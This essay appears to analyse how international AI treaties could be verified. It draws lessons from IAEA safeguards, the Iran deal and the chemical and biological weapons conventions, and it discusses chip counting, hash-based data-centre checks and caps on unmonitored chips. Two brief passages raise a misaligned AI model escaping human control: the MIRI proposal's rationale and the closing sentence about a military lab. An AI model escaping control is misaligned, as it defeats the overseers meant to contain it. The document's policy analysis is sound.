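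States accepted a good deal of intrusion under this system. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and some allowed cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow. Vaynman and Volpe think states could tolerate this intrusion because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the military. Inspecting a military data centre that handles intelligence, logistics and targeting could reveal far more.

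IAEA safeguards contain a military exemption. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine's reactor, because inspecting the submarine would reveal military secrets. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency, promise not to use the material for weapons, and keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. For decades no state used the provision, until Australia and Brazil opened talks with the agency about submarines they plan to build.

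An AI agreement could copy this idea by letting a state keep some chips away from inspectors if it declares how many. In the illustration, that would fix e. The declared number would not show what the exempt chips were doing, and a chip can switch from analysing images to training a model in minutes without keeping any trace of the change. The count therefore protects the other side only if there are too few exempt chips for a forbidden training run. The submarine provision shows that states will write such a clause, but it is largely untested, so it does not show that the clause works.

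The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran exempted certain sites from regular monitoring, but not the state as a whole. It provided for close monitoring of state-owned reactors and centrifuge plants, but no regular monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this design because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose bombing targets. The gap was tolerable because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors were watching the plants that could make them. Training an AI model requires no comparable step outside the base, so an army with enough chips, data and engineers can complete the whole training run inside an exempt site.

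Inspectors also have to know where to look. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states will sometimes bind themselves. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, each of which promises never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Each must also make the same acts a crime for people and companies under its authority. The state thus accepts the ban itself and enforces it on private actors, whereas a company-only agreement would exempt the state. International inspectors visit both military stockpiles and commercial chemical plants.

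Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, including a military one. The host is allowed to cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which eases the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well one would work against a powerful army. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention, and the other members later suspended some of its rights.

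Chemical weapons were easier to give up than AI would be because armies had few uses for them. Vaynman and Volpe report that the main pressure to limit inspections came from industry, which feared for its trade secrets. The analogy supports a narrow ban that applies to everyone, such as one on training above a set size or on building models to design pathogens, but gives no reason to expect armies to open all their computing to inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a more practical parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, since AI chips could be controlled in a similar way.

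The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also binds states completely, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. Defectors eventually exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention relied too much on states' own reports.

The Soviet case is evidence about missing verification, not directly about exemptions, because the convention gave the Soviet Union no exemption. It is relevant to AI because nobody inspects an exempt site either. It also shows that a state can run a programme under a civilian name, so inspectors who visit only companies need the power to check who controls a site. Company secrets can block verification, just as military secrets can. The United States later rejected a proposal to verify compliance with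 the convention, partly to protect proprietary information.

### AI proposals that need little access to state sites

Proposals for AI agreements range from shared company standards to inspectors in military data centres.

| Proposal | Does it need access to state sites? | What company rules at home can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Company-only safety standards | No | Nearly everything: safety frameworks, test results, incident reports |
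| Compute reporting | Not to count chips as factories make and sell them; yes to confirm where the state's chips are | Sales records, customer checks, data-centre reports |
| Chip-based checks | Yes, to install and guard the equipment there | Tested devices and experienced auditors |
| Inspections that include the state | Yes | Trained staff and procedures for protecting secrets |

Standards that apply only to companies are the easiest to agree on. States could require their developers to run the same tests for dangerous abilities, protect their models from theft and report accidents, much like the existing voluntary Seoul commitments. Such an agreement could last without access to state sites, because the US and China each have their own reasons to keep powerful models away from terrorists.

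A safety agreement that exempts the state would hold because it avoids the hardest problem, which is governments' fear of each other's secret military projects. It could reduce accidents and criminal misuse, but it wouldn't ease that fear. If the standards slow companies down, they might even increase the fear, since each side would wonder whether the other's army had taken over the work.

Compute reporting goes further, and could build on the company notifications and data-centre audits that Belfield proposes. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared run. An international agency would check that each country's system worked, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. The risk of losing imports would give governments a strong reason to join, though a weaker one for those that make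 their own chips.

National records for this are patchy. When Belfield wrote in 2024, a US order required companies to report large data centres and training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. China's filing system collects much information about content but little that would help to count chips.

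Reporting can also miss computing done by the state. Cloud companies can check their customers, as banks do, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no such middleman sees the chips an owner runs on its own premises. An intelligence agency is likely to run its most secret work on chips it keeps in-house.

Inspectors could count AI chips where they are made, without entering a military base. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at these companies' sites could record each new chip, then subtract the chips at monitored sites from the total. The remainder would be the most that any state could be hiding or exempting.

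Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had identified the buildings housing only about 15 percent of them. They estimate that roughly a million chips may remain unaccounted for even after further work. That would be more than enough for a secret project, although nobody suggests that one state holds them all.

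### Checks inside state data centres

Chip-based checks try to show what a data centre is doing without revealing its secrets. One version works as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and turn it into short codes called hashes. Nobody can read the data from a hash.
2. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the data stays with the owner.
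3. The owner declares what work the cluster did.
4. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. Inside a sealed computer system, the owner has to produce data that matches both the hashes and the declaration.
5. The system tells the inspectors only whether the work broke the rules.

This has the same purpose as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. If he is right, more agreements become acceptable, because τ can rise without making the inspected state much less secure.

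The equipment needed to verify an international AI agreement isn't ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. States could use the three human layers now, but how well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret military programme would have few, carefully chosen staff, who could go to prison for talking.

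Technical checks also work only at known sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for showing that a cluster ran no undeclared work, but not for finding undeclared clusters. Someone also has to install and guard the devices. An army that accepts them reveals at least the location of its data centre, and perhaps its size, which would help an enemy bomb it.

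*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities so that inspectors see less of those facilities. A defence ministry could put its large training clusters on a separate site from its command systems. This would be less convenient, but it is a much smaller concession than opening a headquarters to inspectors.

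Company rules could help make these checks acceptable. A government could try the devices in commercial data centres first, learn how often they raise false alarms, and train auditors before asking its army to accept them. False alarms matter because a cheater could blame a real violation on a malfunction, and an innocent fault could cause the agreement to collapse. Domestic experience would not replace access to state sites, because devices in company data centres provide no information about military data centres that lack them.

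The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would bind governments as well as companies. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the rough speed used in the illustration, 16 chips would take about five years to complete a prohibited run, so this proposal closes the gap that a larger exemption would leave.

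Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. They think these losses are justified because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control. A government that considers this unlikely has little reason to accept such large losses, and would probably prefer a higher threshold that restricts its army less.

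Small sites are the practical weak point because they are hard to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip data centre looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A state that tries to hide its sites might conceal 10,000 chips or more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put them under the sea. Better training methods make the problem worse by reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

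Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres, even though they assume that armies will use AI for secret work that treaties may have to cover. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI inside weapons, because an army won't let a rival examine the software in its drones.

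### A smaller exemption

These estimates suggest a compromise between exempting the state and inspecting everything it does. An agreement could leave armies free to use and adapt models in secret while requiring every large training run, whoever orders it, to happen at a monitored site. Each state would declare how many chips it keeps outside monitoring, and the agreement would cap that number well below what a forbidden run needs. A government that took over a company's data centre would have to leave the monitoring in place.

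Armies would dislike the cap more than the monitoring. A military that runs thousands of AI agents needs many chips to operate them, and those chips could also train a model. The cap would have to fall as training became more efficient, while armies wanted more computing power. Large military clusters would then need devices that can distinguish running a model from training one, and researchers have not yet shown that such devices work.

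If states reject even this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, two governments could agree never to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Such a rule binds the state without inspections because each side watches its own systems for attacks, although it may struggle to prove who was responsible. But the victim learns of a violation only after the damage has begun. If a military laboratory had a misaligned model, outsiders might not find out until it escaped.
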